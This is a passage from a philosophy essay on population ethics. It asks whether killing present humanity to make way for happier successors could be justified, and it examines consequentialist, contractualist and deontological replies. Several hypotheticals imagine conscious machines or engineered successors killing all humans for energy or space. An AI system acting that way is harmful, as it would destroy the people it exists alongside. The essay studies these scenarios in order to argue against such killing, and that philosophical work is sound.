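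Comparativism can also favour present people at the expense of future people. Arrhenius imagines an energy policy that lengthens the lives of people now alive but produces waste that shortens the lives of future people. Those future people will exist only if the country adopts the policy. Without it, other people would exist instead and live as long as everyone else. Total welfare is the same either way, but comparativism favours the policy, because present people would be worse off without it and the future people could not have existed otherwise. The comparativist can reply that avoiding comparative harm is worth some inequality. This reply is consistent, but it may be hard to justify to the people whose lives the waste shortens.

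Enough additional people can outweigh the harm even when it gets extra weight. Arrhenius gives an example with two possible outcomes. In the first, ten people have lives worth 10 each, for a total of 100. In the second, the same ten have lives worth 1 each, and so do two hundred additional people. The ten then have 10 units of welfare and 90 units of comparative harm, so they contribute −80. The additional people contribute 200, for a total of 120. Comparativism therefore ranks the second outcome higher, although the original ten each lose nine-tenths of the welfare they could have had. Arrhenius proves that for any finite weight on the harm, some number of additional people will be enough to outweigh it.

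### Leaving out the successors' happiness

We can avoid this result by giving no credit for the happiness of the newcomers. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argues that a utilitarian should do this anyway. In his view, utilitarianism tells us to make people as happy as possible, so an act's effect on happiness counts only if it changes how happy someone would otherwise have been. Creating a happy child doesn't make that child happier than it would otherwise have been, because it would not have existed. Having the child might please its grandparents, but its own happiness gives nobody a moral reason to create it.

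Narveson illustrates this with a country called Fervia. The king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon increase greatly because a city of very happy Martians is about to become part of the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thinks the king has changed which people he means by "Fervians". The same could happen with "humanity". If we define it to include our successors, replacing us could make humanity happier without any human being gaining anything.

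Suppose we rank outcomes only by the welfare of those who exist whichever option we choose. In the example, people now alive get 320 billion units if humanity continues and −8 billion if they are killed. The successors' welfare is not counted, so humanity continuing ranks higher whether the gain from replacing it is 1 per cent or a million per cent.

But this protection applies only if the successors' existence depends on the killing. If eight billion of them already existed, their welfare would count as much as ours. Killing us would then be better if it gave each of them more than 41 extra units, for instance by freeing up energy they need. A person-affecting utilitarian could therefore object to creating successors in our place, but later have to approve of existing successors killing us for energy.

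It is also hard to be neutral about creating happy people without being neutral about too much else. In *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) imagines that the Earth will be vaporised next year, painlessly killing everyone. We can prevent this and secure a thousand more generations, but only if everyone now alive goes through a period of suffering slightly worse for them than painless death. If we have no reason to ensure that later generations exist, we should let the Earth be vaporised. Thomas also warns that neutrality about new lives can turn into neutrality between creating good lives and creating bad ones.

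Narveson tried to avoid this last problem by looking at how we break moral rules. On his account, a duty can be broken only if there is a victim. Parents who decide not to have a happy child do not break the duty to make everyone as happy as possible, because there is no child they have failed to make happy. Parents who have a child knowing that its life will be wretched do break the duty not to inflict misery, because the child exists and they have inflicted misery on it.

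Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, similarly argues that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will suffer real misery, not because misery threatens someone who might exist. Critics can answer that creating a happy person likewise brings real happiness to an actual person. Narveson has explained why failing to create that happiness breaks no duty, but he has not shown that the happiness doesn't make the outcome better. A consequentialist needs to know which outcome is better before deciding what anyone's duty is.

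We could build his conclusion into the ranking by counting the misery of new people against an outcome but never counting their happiness in its favour. This can again make killing everyone the better outcome. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 996 billion future humans in the example would have a miserable life worth −40. Their misery comes to about 398 billion units, more than the 328 billion that people now alive would lose by dying. If the successors would never be miserable, replacing humanity ranks above letting it continue. Killing everyone and creating nobody ranks just as high, because the successors' happiness doesn't count.

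Singer wanted to exempt only persons, who can want to go on living, and he relied on the claim that satisfying a newly created desire only makes up for having created it. McMahan accepts this for desires that matter only if we will be alive, such as many desires for a drink of water. He thinks it fails for desires that give us a reason to stay alive, such as a wish to finish a book. Having and satisfying such desires is a large part of what makes a life go well, and newly created persons would have them too.

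McMahan replaces the exemption with a difference of degree. He thinks the strength of our present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely our minds now are connected with our minds then. A newborn is only weakly connected with the adult it may become, so it has a weak interest in that adult's happiness. A forty-year-old normally has a much stronger interest in living to eighty. McMahan also thinks we have more reason to satisfy an existing interest than to produce an equal benefit by creating someone.

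This could become a ranking in which the welfare of people whose existence depends on our choice counts for less. In the example, people now alive lose 328 billion units of welfare by being killed, while the lives created afterwards contain 1,120 billion more units than if humanity continues. Replacement ranks worse than continuing if each of those extra units counts for less than about 29 per cent of its full value. The discount applies to our great-grandchildren as well as to the successors. As McMahan accepts, enough newcomers could still outweigh an existing person's interest in living, perhaps even if the newcomers were animals.

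### Suffering that happiness cannot outweigh

The rankings so far, apart from the person-affecting ones, let enough happiness make up in the sum for any harm. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument that some lives contain too much suffering for this to be possible. The argument has two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
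2. Adding happy people to the world makes it worse if we also add enough people whose lives are not worth living.

If one tortured life were no worse than a thousand mildly bad ones, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion mildly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. The same contradiction follows for any number in place of a thousand, so one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives. By the second premise, some number of mildly bad lives outweighs any population of happy people. A single tortured life is worse than all of those mildly bad lives together, so it outweighs the happy people too.

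The argument also assumes that we can always compare two outcomes, that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking. Mogensen is interested in what we have to give up if we don't accept the conclusion, and he does not claim that we should accept it.

If the conclusion is true, a single victim can be enough to rule out a replacement, even if the successors fill a galaxy, but only if that victim's life as a whole is terrible. The victims in the example have forty good years before they die, so each has a lifetime welfare of 39. Their deaths could be very painful without making their whole lives tortured ones. The argument would apply more readily to a child who had known hardly anything but the catastrophe than to that child's parents.

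If no amount of happiness in other people's lives can outweigh a tortured life, then humanity's survival could also be worse than its extinction. If one in a million of the 996 billion future humans would have a tortured life, there would be 996,000 such lives, and it would be better if no more people came to exist. Killing everyone painlessly would prevent all those lives. Killing everyone violently would also prevent them, and would still be better than survival if fewer than 996,000 of the victims' lives became that bad as a result. A successor who never suffered so badly could safely be added afterwards, but an empty world would also avoid the suffering. This resembles the older objection to negative utilitarianism.

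Mogensen mentions two ways to soften this. First, we could set the threshold at a life so wretched that we aren't sure anyone will live it. Second, the argument only ranks populations, so we can't conclude from it alone what anyone should do, and there may be other reasons to preserve humanity. Giving up the assumption that we can always compare two outcomes helps much less. We would still have to conclude that some number of tortured lives cannot be outweighed, and even ten billion would be a small number if the future is as large as some estimates suggest.

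We could avoid the problem altogether by accepting that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones. Alternatively, we could hold that some lives are so good that adding them is worthwhile however many lousy lives come with them. Mogensen describes a theory of this second kind, which gives each life one score for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and another for everything more trivial. It ranks outcomes by their total on the first score and uses the second only to break ties. This might make the worst suffering easier to outweigh, and a successor with more deep goods in total could still outweigh the harm to the victims.

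Many people feel sure that no amount of happiness could justify some kinds of suffering, and often cite Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. Mogensen doubts that the story supports this view. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that saving her would destroy Omelas, he no longer finds it obvious that she should be saved. He thinks readers object to what the citizens do to the child. If so, adjusting the value of the outcome may be the wrong way to express the objection.

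### Counting the killings themselves

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed that a consequentialist could treat violations of rights as bad outcomes in themselves. Gotoh, in *A Coherent Goals-Rights System in the Light of Political Liberalism*, explains that Sen regarded even a private action as part of the state of society that results. A description of an outcome can therefore include both how much welfare there was and the fact that somebody killed eight billion people. We can then weigh the killings against other things that matter.

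If each killing counts as a loss of *r* units in addition to its effect on welfare, replacement adds a loss of 8 billion × *r* units. This outweighs a gain of 1 per cent if *r* is above 99, which is somewhat more than the welfare in a whole life. Many people would think a murder is at least that bad.

However, a consequentialist who counts murders will want fewer of them, and people will presumably keep murdering one another as long as they exist. If more than about one in 125 of the future humans in the example would be murdered, there would be more murders over the next 10,000 years than if somebody killed everyone today. If the successors never kill, the badness of murder becomes a reason to replace us. Sen also thought that how bad an outcome is can depend on the position of the person judging it, so that a killer has a special reason to be concerned about his own killings. This view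 could avoid the conclusion that murder is a reason to replace us, but it brings the ranking very close to a simple prohibition on killing.

### What happens when the gain grows

Several of these rules can block a gain of 1 per cent with weights that are not obviously absurd. They need much larger weights if the successors are happier. The next table gives the smallest weight that would block replacement in the example, if the only alternative is for humanity to continue:

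| | 1% gain | 10% gain | 100% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level, in units per life | 198 | 1,998 | 19,998 |
| Extra weight on the victims' comparative harm | 2.4 | 24 | 244 |
| Existing people's welfare, relative to that of people whose existence depends on the choice | 3.4 times | 25 times | 245 times |
| Loss for each killing, in units | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |

However large a weight a consequentialist chooses at the start, a large enough gain will outweigh the harm, because each victim loses the same forty-one units whatever follows. With an extra weight of 1,000 on comparative harm, replacement again ranks higher if the successors are slightly more than five times as happy as we are. If they are only 1 per cent happier, a future of about 4.1 million years would be enough.

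We could instead give comparative harm lexical priority, which means that no amount of welfare can make up for any increase in it. No successor could then justify the killing. But Arrhenius points out that the smallest harms would also have this priority. Suppose that we can give a vast number of future people excellent lives, but only if one person suffers a pinprick. If we spare her, different future people will exist instead, with lives barely worth living. On this view we should spare her.

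It would be more sensible to give lexical priority only to serious harms such as being killed. Mogensen notes the general objection that such rankings are hard to extend to risky choices without absurd results. Building a railway might kill someone, so if no benefit can outweigh even a small chance of a death, nobody may build one. If a small enough chance can be outweighed, we have to say how small. A ruler with a sufficiently reliable painless method might then claim that the chance of harming any particular person was below the limit until the moment he used it.

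## Why a successor's good life does not repay the dead

On most consequentialist rankings, a large enough gain outweighs the victims' loss, but this means only that the gain is larger than the loss. The people who bore the loss may have received nothing, and something bad may remain even if they received a great deal.

### Outweighing, compensating and cancelling

Suppose a town floods a valley to make a reservoir. The water is worth £10 million to the townspeople, and a farmer whose land is flooded loses £300,000. The gain outweighs her loss even if she is paid nothing. If the town pays her enough to leave her as well off as before, it compensates her. Cancelling the harm would mean leaving nothing bad behind, and the town has not done that, because the orchard her grandfather planted is still under water. People seldom cancel a harm, but a bank that takes £50 from the wrong account might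 do so by returning the money before the customer notices.

In the invented example of the eight billion, all the extra welfare from a replacement goes to the successors. To be compensated, each victim would have to receive something worth forty years of life. Even if Handfield is right that finishing the victims' projects would benefit them, that benefit would hardly be worth that much.

When a victim has died, courts often pay the heirs. *Historical Responsibility and Liberal Society* (Thompson, 2009) discusses a difficulty with doing this for slavery. If the enslaved people were owed reparation for what others did to them, it is hard to see how anyone else could inherit it. Their descendants may also have a claim if they still suffer from the effects, but it would be for their own losses. After a harmful transition there are no human heirs. The successors might regard themselves as heirs,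 but they gained from the deaths, and paying the victims' compensation to themselves would repay nobody.

A wrongdoer may still owe something after paying full compensation. Bennett (2026) argues in *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice* that the most basic effect of wrongdoing is to give the wrongdoer penitential obligations, which paying for the damage does not discharge. If the town flooded the valley illegally, it owes the farmer an apology as well as compensation.

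The passage of time may cancel a duty to redress a harm, but it doesn't make the harm any less bad for its victims. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht 2025) responds to the supersession thesis, which holds that circumstances can change so much after an injustice that the present demands of justice override the demand for redress. For example, the great-grandchildren of people who stole some land may now have nowhere else to live. That may change what the living should do now, but the theft still happened, and its victims still spent their lives without the land. Likewise, successors who flourished for a million years might owe nobody anything, but the deaths at the start would be no less bad for those who died.

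### Sacrifices within a life and between lives

*The Separateness of Persons Objection* uses the example of a visit to the dentist, where the patient who puts up with unpleasant treatment is the same person who avoids worse pain later. Everyone accepts such trades within one life, and utilitarians also accept them between lives. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism takes a principle that makes sense for one person and applies it to a whole society, and therefore "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

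Robert Nozick made a similar objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Making some people bear costs for the good of society is different from bearing a cost for one's own later good, because society is not a further being who lives through both the cost and the benefit. There are only separate people with one life each, and when we use one of them for the sake of others, that person loses and the others gain.

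Rawls favoured redistribution to the worst off, while Nozick thought that taxing people for this purpose violated their rights. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces this political disagreement to their different views about which aspects of being a person matter morally.

Hare thought the objection rested on a misunderstanding. In a passage quoted in Philosophy, et cetera's *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005), he argues that equal concern for people means giving their interests equal weight, as a prudent person does with his own present and future interests. Hare is right that utilitarians can do this without forgetting that the interests belong to different people. But when a prudent person gives something up for later, he receives the benefit himself. When one person loses so that another can gain, the benefit goes to someone else. Equal concern may show that the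 gain outweighs the loss, but it does not compensate the person who lost.

A more serious difficulty is that governments trade some people's losses against other people's gains all the time, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. Suppose a vaccine would kill ten people in a country of ten million but prevent a disease that would kill 1,000. Most of us would approve of the vaccine, even though those ten get nothing in return for their lives. If the separateness of persons ruled out every uncompensated loss, it would rule out vaccines, roads and most building work.

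In the vaccine case, the government can justify the vaccine to each person, including the ten. Before anyone knew who would react badly, it cut everybody's chance of dying from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Killing everyone to make room for successors makes early death certain for every person alive. We also can't tell the victims that they might have been successors, because they never had any chance of that.

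Some ordinary policies do not benefit the people who bear the burden of them, even as a gamble. In *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1979) says we might be obliged to conserve coal for the twenty-second century even if this left people now living worse off overall. Like the energy policy in Arrhenius's example, conserving coal affects who will exist later, because it changes whom people marry and when they conceive. If we burned the coal instead, different people would live in the twenty-second century, and they would be no worse off for our having burned it, provided their lives were worth living. So the people who conserve bear a burden, even though no particular person would have been worse off if they had refused. This is quite close to bearing a burden for the sake of successors.

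If the separateness of persons ruled out every sacrifice by some people for the benefit of others, it would rule out conservation too. But someone who lives in a colder house for the sake of the next century keeps nearly everything that makes life good, and others can share the burden or compensate her. A person who is killed loses everything she had left, and nobody can compensate her afterwards. The remaining objection is that a trade which takes everything from some people needs a justification that could be offered to them, and people who are told that the total is higher learn only that others gained.

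Somebody might reply that the victims were compensated in advance. Adams makes a similar argument about a society that taxes its members to keep its population steady. Those who would gain if the policy ended owe their existence to earlier generations who bore the same burden, so he thinks it is not unfair to ask them to bear it too. We all owe our existence to past wars and plagues, so by the same reasoning it might not be unfair for a catastrophe that produces successors to fall on us.

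But Adams adds a restriction that blocks this use of the argument. The benefits people have already received must be instances of the end for which the evils are necessary, not accidental side effects. If a travel ban once happened to keep you off a flight that crashed, it does not follow that the ban is fair to you now. He thinks God may permit evils partly so that people like us will exist, but those who started the First World War had no such purpose. As a non-consequentialist, he also says that even the best obtainable outcome would not by itself justify an action that was unjust or unkind to individuals. He would strongly prefer that the human race be preserved rather than replaced by "a more excellent species", and he does not think less of himself for this preference.

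### Gold for people who did not need it

In a 1999 essay on the ethics of having children, the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that it matters whether a harm spares people something worse or only brings them "pure benefits", which are goods that don't also remove or prevent a harm. Her argument bears directly on harms imposed for the sake of successors.

Shiffrin's main example is a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He can't visit them or ask them what they want, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He takes care not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may decide that he is better off overall. Shiffrin thinks he still has a complaint, because he never agreed to risk his arm for a fortune he did not need. A rescuer who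 broke an unconscious man's arm while pulling him out of danger would be in a very different position, because we may assume that people would accept a broken arm to escape death, but not to become rich.

A harmful transition is much harder to justify than the falling gold. The injured islander at least received $5 million, whereas the people killed to make way for successors receive nothing. The islanders could not be asked for their consent, but the eight billion people alive now could be. The successors also do not need to be rescued, since they are not poor, lonely or in pain before they exist. At most, existing is a pure benefit to them, and some philosophers doubt that existence can benefit anyone.

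Shiffrin's distinction makes ordinary procreation harder to justify, because any child is sure to suffer some harm and a child who is never conceived needs no rescue. That was a large part of Shiffrin's point, but some readers will take it as evidence that she has drawn the distinction too sharply. We also impose small harms for the sake of pure benefits when we tax people to pay for concerts, and parents do so when they make reluctant children practise the piano. But one can think that small harms are sometimes acceptable for the sake of large pure benefits and still deny that killing is. A total utilitarian has to reject the distinction altogether, but the islander with the broken arm is a reason to keep it.

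The argument is also weaker if the successors already exist and are miserable. Suppose a population of conscious machines is in constant pain and can get relief only by taking energy that people need to live. These machines need rescue, so Shiffrin's distinction no longer counts against helping them, although it wouldn't follow that they may kill us for the energy.

### Being glad to exist

Suppose that five hundred years after the killing, a successor learns how her world began. She likes her life, and her people's lives are good. Her approval might seem to count in favour of the killing, if only because no one else is left to ask.

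The successor can't complain on her own behalf about the killing that made her existence possible. Adams writes that his parents would probably never have met without the First World War, and that our existence depends on a larger proportion of past evils the further back in history we go. He concludes that if our lives are worth living on the whole, evils that were necessary for our existence cannot have injured us. The successor is in the same position, but the fact that the killing did not wrong her doesn't show whether it wronged the people who died.

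A harder question is whether she can be glad to exist and also wish the killing had not happened, since without it there would be no one like her. Saul Smilansky, in *Morally, should we prefer never to have existed?* (2013), thinks that we face this choice ourselves, and that morally we must prefer that atrocities such as the Holocaust had not occurred, even though we would then never have lived.

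Johnson, in *Morally, we should prefer to exist*, replies that it is possible to regret an atrocity without regretting one's own existence. On the account of regret that he takes from Smilansky, we should regret something only if the most similar history without it would have been better. Applied to the successor, Johnson's model has four possible histories:

| History | Similarity to what happened | Value |
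|---|---|---|
| The killing happens and successors follow | What happened | Third best |
| The killing happens and nobody follows | Most similar alternative | Worst |
| No killing, and no successors | Less similar | Second best |
| No killing, but the same successors exist | Least similar | Best |

A successor should regret the killing, because in the most similar history without it, humanity carries on and the successors never exist, and that history is better than what happened. But she need not regret that she exists. The most similar history without the successors is one in which everyone still dies and the machines that were to follow fail to start, which is worse.

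Whether a successor can regret the killings without regretting her own existence depends on how the successors came about. If the same machine killed everyone and built the successors, perhaps the most similar history without the killings is one in which nobody switched it on. She would then have to regret her existence as well. In any case, Johnson disagrees with Smilansky less than his title suggests. His own ranking puts a history with neither the atrocity nor us above the actual one. He has shown that we need not regret our existence taken by itself, but not that we should prefer to exist if that required the atrocity.

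In *History and Persons*, Kahane thinks it would be monstrous and preposterous to treat the horrors of history as necessary evils because they led to us. We can be glad that, given those horrors, further accidents led to our birth, and still wish without qualification that the horrors had not happened. A successor could take the same attitude to the killing that preceded it, so its gladness about existing would do little to endorse the killers.

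Kahane also notices that such wishes tend to extend to earlier and earlier events. If the Black Death had never happened, there would almost certainly have been no First World War and no Holocaust, but the people who died in them would never have existed either. A successor who looked only for the history with the least suffering might wish that the Black Death had never happened, even though the eight billion people her founders killed would then never have existed. If she regrets the killing for the victims' own sake, she has to wish for a history in which they live, which gives her a reason to wish away the killing but not the events before it.

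R. Jay Wallace believes that gladness commits us to much more than Kahane allows. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he explains that affirming something, in his sense, involves a preference, rather like an intention, that it should not have been otherwise. Loving a person involves affirming that the person exists, and therefore also affirming whatever was historically necessary for that person to exist. His main example is a girl who decides to have a child when she is far too young to look after it properly. She ought not to have done so, but once she loves the child, she cannot wish on balance that she had decided differently.

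If Wallace is right, the successor's love for her friends may commit her to affirming the deaths of eight billion people. He accepts similar conclusions about us. He thinks that, for all we know, our attachments commit us to affirming atrocities that nobody could regard as worthy of affirmation, and he calls this a modest form of nihilism.

But Wallace denies that such affirmation justifies anything. The girl's decision was wrong, and her later love for the child does not make it right. Thomas Nagel's review of Wallace's book *The View from Here*, in the London Review of Books, gives a simpler case. A friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, and the plane you miss crashes and kills everyone on board. You can't regret that he broke his promise, but he should still have kept it. On Wallace's view, then, even a successor who could not wish the killing undone would have no reason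 to think it justified.

Nagel doubts that our affirmations reach so far back. He suggests something like a statute of limitations, which would let us treat much of the world we did not create as given. This may be sensible advice for people who want to get on with their lives, but it would be too convenient an excuse for the first generation of successors, because their world would have begun only a few years before they did.

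There is also reason not to put much weight on this kind of approval. Whoever plans the killing can predict that the successors will be glad to exist, because he is designing them to have good lives. A different kind of successor he designed would be glad too. If he spared humanity, billions of later humans would be glad to exist, and glad that he had changed his mind. Each population's gladness supports the choice that led to it, so the planner cannot use it to decide between the choices.

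### A second family

Many Holocaust survivors whose spouses and children had been murdered remarried after the war and had more children. A daughter born to such a marriage in 1948 might have had a father whose first wife and two sons died in a death camp. If they had lived, he would have gone home to them, and she would not exist. Her existence depends on the murder of her half-brothers as directly as a successor's could depend on the deaths of human beings.

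Her father is alive, so her existence may do a great deal for him. His second family may give him back some of the happiness he lost, and in that sense can partly compensate him, though he might well object to the word. Her existence does nothing for the two boys. Nobody would tell him that having a wife and child again makes the murders less bad for those who died.

The daughter can also be glad to be alive without approving of the murders. Kahane feels this way about his own life, and writes that he would almost certainly not exist if the Holocaust had not occurred. The father's case is harder for Wallace, whose view implies that the father's love for his daughter commits him to affirming what was necessary for her existence. But it is hard to believe that he would love her any less if he were willing to have stopped the murders. Adams holds that love has to include gladness that the other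 person exists. The father is glad that his daughter exists, and he need not also be glad of what made her existence possible.

Wallace could answer that the father is deeply ambivalent. In *Replies*, Wallace understands the relevant kind of regret as a definite answer to whether one would have changed things if one could. A father who tries to picture his daughter never having existed may be unable to give a definite answer, and this seems true to how such a person might feel. But he hesitates because he loves her, and it would be cruel to treat his hesitation as evidence that his sons' deaths were acceptable.

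Descendants of the perpetrators face a related problem. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Apology Paradox* (2019), Janna Thompson asks how people can sincerely apologise for ancestral crimes on which their own existence depends. An apology requires regret, and regretting the crimes seems to involve wishing one had never existed. She answers that the descendants regret owing their existence to injustice, and prefer a possible world in which their existence did not depend on the crimes. A German whose grandparents met while working for the occupation of Poland could say this honestly. Kahane might object that this preferred world is a fantasy, since regret should concern things that could realistically have happened. But the grandson can instead say that it would have been better if the crimes had not happened, even though he would not have been born.

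In the abstract of *The Good, the Bad, and the Nonidentity Problem*, Smilansky writes that there are good reasons to be sceptical about people's resentment of past wrongs to their own group, and takes Jewish history as an especially acute case. The daughter may have trouble resenting the Holocaust as an injury to herself, at least so far as it was necessary for her birth, but she can resent it on behalf of two boys she never met. A successor could likewise resent our extinction on our behalf, and would be mistaken to think that her own good fortune made up for the harm to us.

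### When the successor is the same person

Everything so far assumes that the successors and the victims are different people. If people survive a painful change in a new form, their later happiness can compensate them for the pain.

How much a successor's good life repays the dead may be a matter of degree, because on McMahan's view our interest in a future good is weaker the less closely our present minds are connected with our future ones. In *It Might Have Been!*, McMahan counts memory and continuity of character, beliefs and desires among these connections. Suppose that conversion into a machine will cause someone 10 units of suffering and bring 100 units of happiness later. If the connections would hold at half their full strength, the happiness is worth 50 units to her now, and the suffering may be worth accepting. At a twentieth of full strength, the happiness is worth 5, and she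 would be suffering mostly for the benefit of someone rather like a stranger.

McMahan also describes a case in which engineers gradually rearrange a woman's brain over forty hours, replacing all her memories and traits with new ones while she remains conscious. He thinks it would be rational for her to be afraid if she knew that someone would torture her body afterwards. This suggests that continuous consciousness alone can give her some stake in what happens later. He adds that we may be less sensitive to how strongly we are connected to a future person when we fear suffering than when we look forward to good things. It might be rational for her to dread the torture but look forward only a little to an equally great happiness.

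Uploading is a harder case because McMahan and Parfit disagree about what survival requires. McMahan thinks the relations that matter depend on physical continuity in the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness, so on his view an upload that destroyed the brain would not preserve them. Parfit required no such continuity. *Persons in Prospect* quotes his claim that "being destroyed and Replicated is about as good as ordinary survival". If Parfit was right, a happy upload could make up for a frightening procedure even if the upload was not strictly the same person. On McMahan's view, the upload's happiness would not compensate the person who went through the procedure.

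Altering a person is not justified just because she later says she is content. Adams discusses Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and went on to live a happy and accomplished life. He thinks that as an adult she had no reason to wish, for her own sake, that this had never happened, even if she would have been happier with sight and hearing, because that other life would have contained almost nothing she cared about. That does not show it would have been acceptable to make her blind and deaf. Adams says that in judging the person who acts, what is preferable before the action is generally more relevant than what is preferable afterward. A forced conversion could produce beings as attached to their new lives as Keller was to hers, even though they had been unwilling beforehand.

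### Justified acts that leave a complaint

Even a justified harm can leave something owed to the person who suffered it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone thinks the hiker acts rightly but should still pay for the furniture. Philosophers call this kind of remaining obligation moral residue.

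Bernard Williams's Gauguin, loosely based on the painter, abandons his wife and children to go to the South Seas, where he produces the work that gives his life its meaning. Williams thought that success would justify the choice retroactively, at least for Gauguin himself. Wallace disagrees. According to Nagel's review, he thinks Gauguin should be deeply ambivalent even if he succeeds, because his wife and children still exist and still have claims on him. The young mother's case is different, because her daughter, the person who could complain of having deserved better care, is glad to have been born.

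The people killed in a harmful transition no longer exist, but it would be strange if that reduced what their killer owes them, since he would then owe less to victims he had killed than to victims he had merely deserted. In the young mother's case, the complaint disappears because the person who had it now prefers what happened. The people killed in the transition never came to prefer it, and the successors cannot do so on their behalf.

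So even if killing everyone could be justified, perhaps as the only way to prevent something far worse, the victims would still have a complaint. Unlike the hiker, who can find the cabin's owner and send the money, someone who kills everyone knows beforehand that he can never compensate his victims.

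## Prohibitions on killing and whether very high stakes lift them

Deontologists can object to a harmful transition without knowing how happy the successors will be. In their view, no one has the right to kill everyone to make room for better beings. But many deontologists also accept that the prohibition on killing can be lifted to prevent a bad enough catastrophe, and a utilitarian may hope that losing a very good future counts as one.

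### How a constraint works

A constraint is a moral rule that limits what people may do in pursuit of good outcomes. The rules of chess work similarly. A player wants to win, but she may not move her opponent's pieces, however strong a position that would give her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, on the most familiar deontological views, each person should obey such rules rather than try to bring about as much obedience as possible.

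Sen's way of counting rights violations includes each killing in the sum, so a large enough gain can still outweigh it. A constraint instead limits the options we may choose from. In the example of the eight billion, a deontologist can accept that replacement leads to the greater total. But she thinks we may use such totals only to choose among options in which we kill no innocent people, so she rules out killing everyone, whether the successors would be 1 per cent or a hundred times happier than we are.

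We also owe this duty to particular people. According to the Encyclopedia, one advantage of deontology is that it can explain why those people are entitled to complain when someone breaches the duty. This is harder to explain if wrongdoing is only a failure to bring about the best state of affairs.

### A ruler, an engineer and an astronomer

Deontologists disagree about what exactly the constraint forbids. Three cases show how much depends on this:

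- A ruler poisons everyone so that successors can have the Earth.
- An engineer builds the successors. He doesn't want anyone to die, but he expects them to kill everyone.
- An astronomer could deflect an asteroid by pressing a button. She leaves the button alone, knowing that the impact will kill every human being and that conscious machines in deep shelters will survive and flourish.

If the deaths, the successors and the alternatives were equally good or bad in all three cases, a total utilitarian would judge the three people's acts alike.

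Most deontologists would condemn the ruler, since he both causes the deaths and intends them. But one influential version of deontology finds it surprisingly hard to condemn him. It centres on the right not to be used as a means to other people's benefit without one's consent. This right explains why a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for his organs, while a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. The surgeon needs the patient's body to save other people, but the bystander doesn't need the one worker, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

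The ruler doesn't need his victims' bodies either, since his successors would do equally well on an Earth where nobody had ever lived. According to the Encyclopedia, philosophers who hold this view have to rely on consequentialist rules to condemn killings that don't use anyone, and those rules are no help if the successors make the consequences of killing better on balance. On this view, a machine would violate the right if it killed us for the atoms in our bodies, but not if it killed us only for the space we occupy. It is hard to see why this difference should matter to the victims, which is a good reason to think the constraint has to cover killing as such.

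The engineer can appeal to the distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, forbids us to intend an evil such as the death of an innocent person, either as an end or as a means. It may permit an act that we merely foresee will cause such a death, if the consequences are good enough. In a common example, a pilot bombs a munitions factory knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby, but would be delighted to learn that they were all away. The engineer would also be delighted if the successors left people alone. The ruler would not be if his successors need the space, because his plan works only if people are gone.

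Critics such as Jonathan Bennett doubt that foreseeing a death with certainty differs from intending it. People may also choose their intentions to suit the rule, a kind of manoeuvre the legal scholar Leo Katz calls avoision. For example, a ruler who knew about double effect might decide that his only aim was to build successors.

The engineer can also say that the successors, not he, will do the killing. One part of the distinction between doing and allowing harm separates causing a death from enabling someone else to cause it. In the Encyclopedia's example, a man may drive terrorists to where they can kill a policeman if his own family will otherwise die, but he may not kill the policeman himself to save them. This distinction helps the engineer only if the successors are agents who act for their own purposes. If they would kill as predictably as a bomb goes off, it is more natural to say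 that he kills everyone.

Oddly, this implies that the more the successors resemble persons, the less the killing is the engineer's own act. But he still bears considerable blame. He could build something else, whereas others have forced a terrible choice on the driver. He also makes the killers, which is worse than giving a lift to killers who already exist. In practice he would probably be unsure what the successors would do, and deontologists have only recently begun to ask how constraints apply to acts that might violate them.

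The astronomer doesn't cause any deaths. Deontological prohibitions mostly concern killing, such as holding a baby's head under water, rather than failing to save someone, such as walking past a baby drowning in a puddle. On a view that focuses on causing, she has a duty to save people, but good enough consequences can outweigh it. If a happy machine civilisation is good enough, she is permitted not to press the button.

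Deontologists have some ways to resist this conclusion. The astronomer would have a stricter duty if she had a special relationship with the people in danger, as a parent has with a child, or perhaps if governments had hired her to watch for asteroids. On a view that focuses on intention, her reason for doing nothing also matters. If she wants people dead so that the machines can have the planet, she intends the deaths as much as the ruler does. James Rachels and others think that letting someone die is as blameworthy as killing when the death would be easy to prevent. That view makes it easy to condemn the astronomer, but it also removes much of the difference between a prohibition on killing and a general duty to keep people alive.

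### What existing people could reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism starts from what we can justify to each person. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, quote his formula that an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject". To test a principle, we compare how strongly each person could object to it on her own behalf with how strongly others could object to the alternatives. We do not add up many people's small objections to outweigh one person's large one.

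Finneron-Burns applies this theory to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can use only the last two. No one can object to the loss of civilisation on her own behalf, although a person might suffer from knowing that progress she had contributed to would come to nothing, and that suffering would count as trauma.

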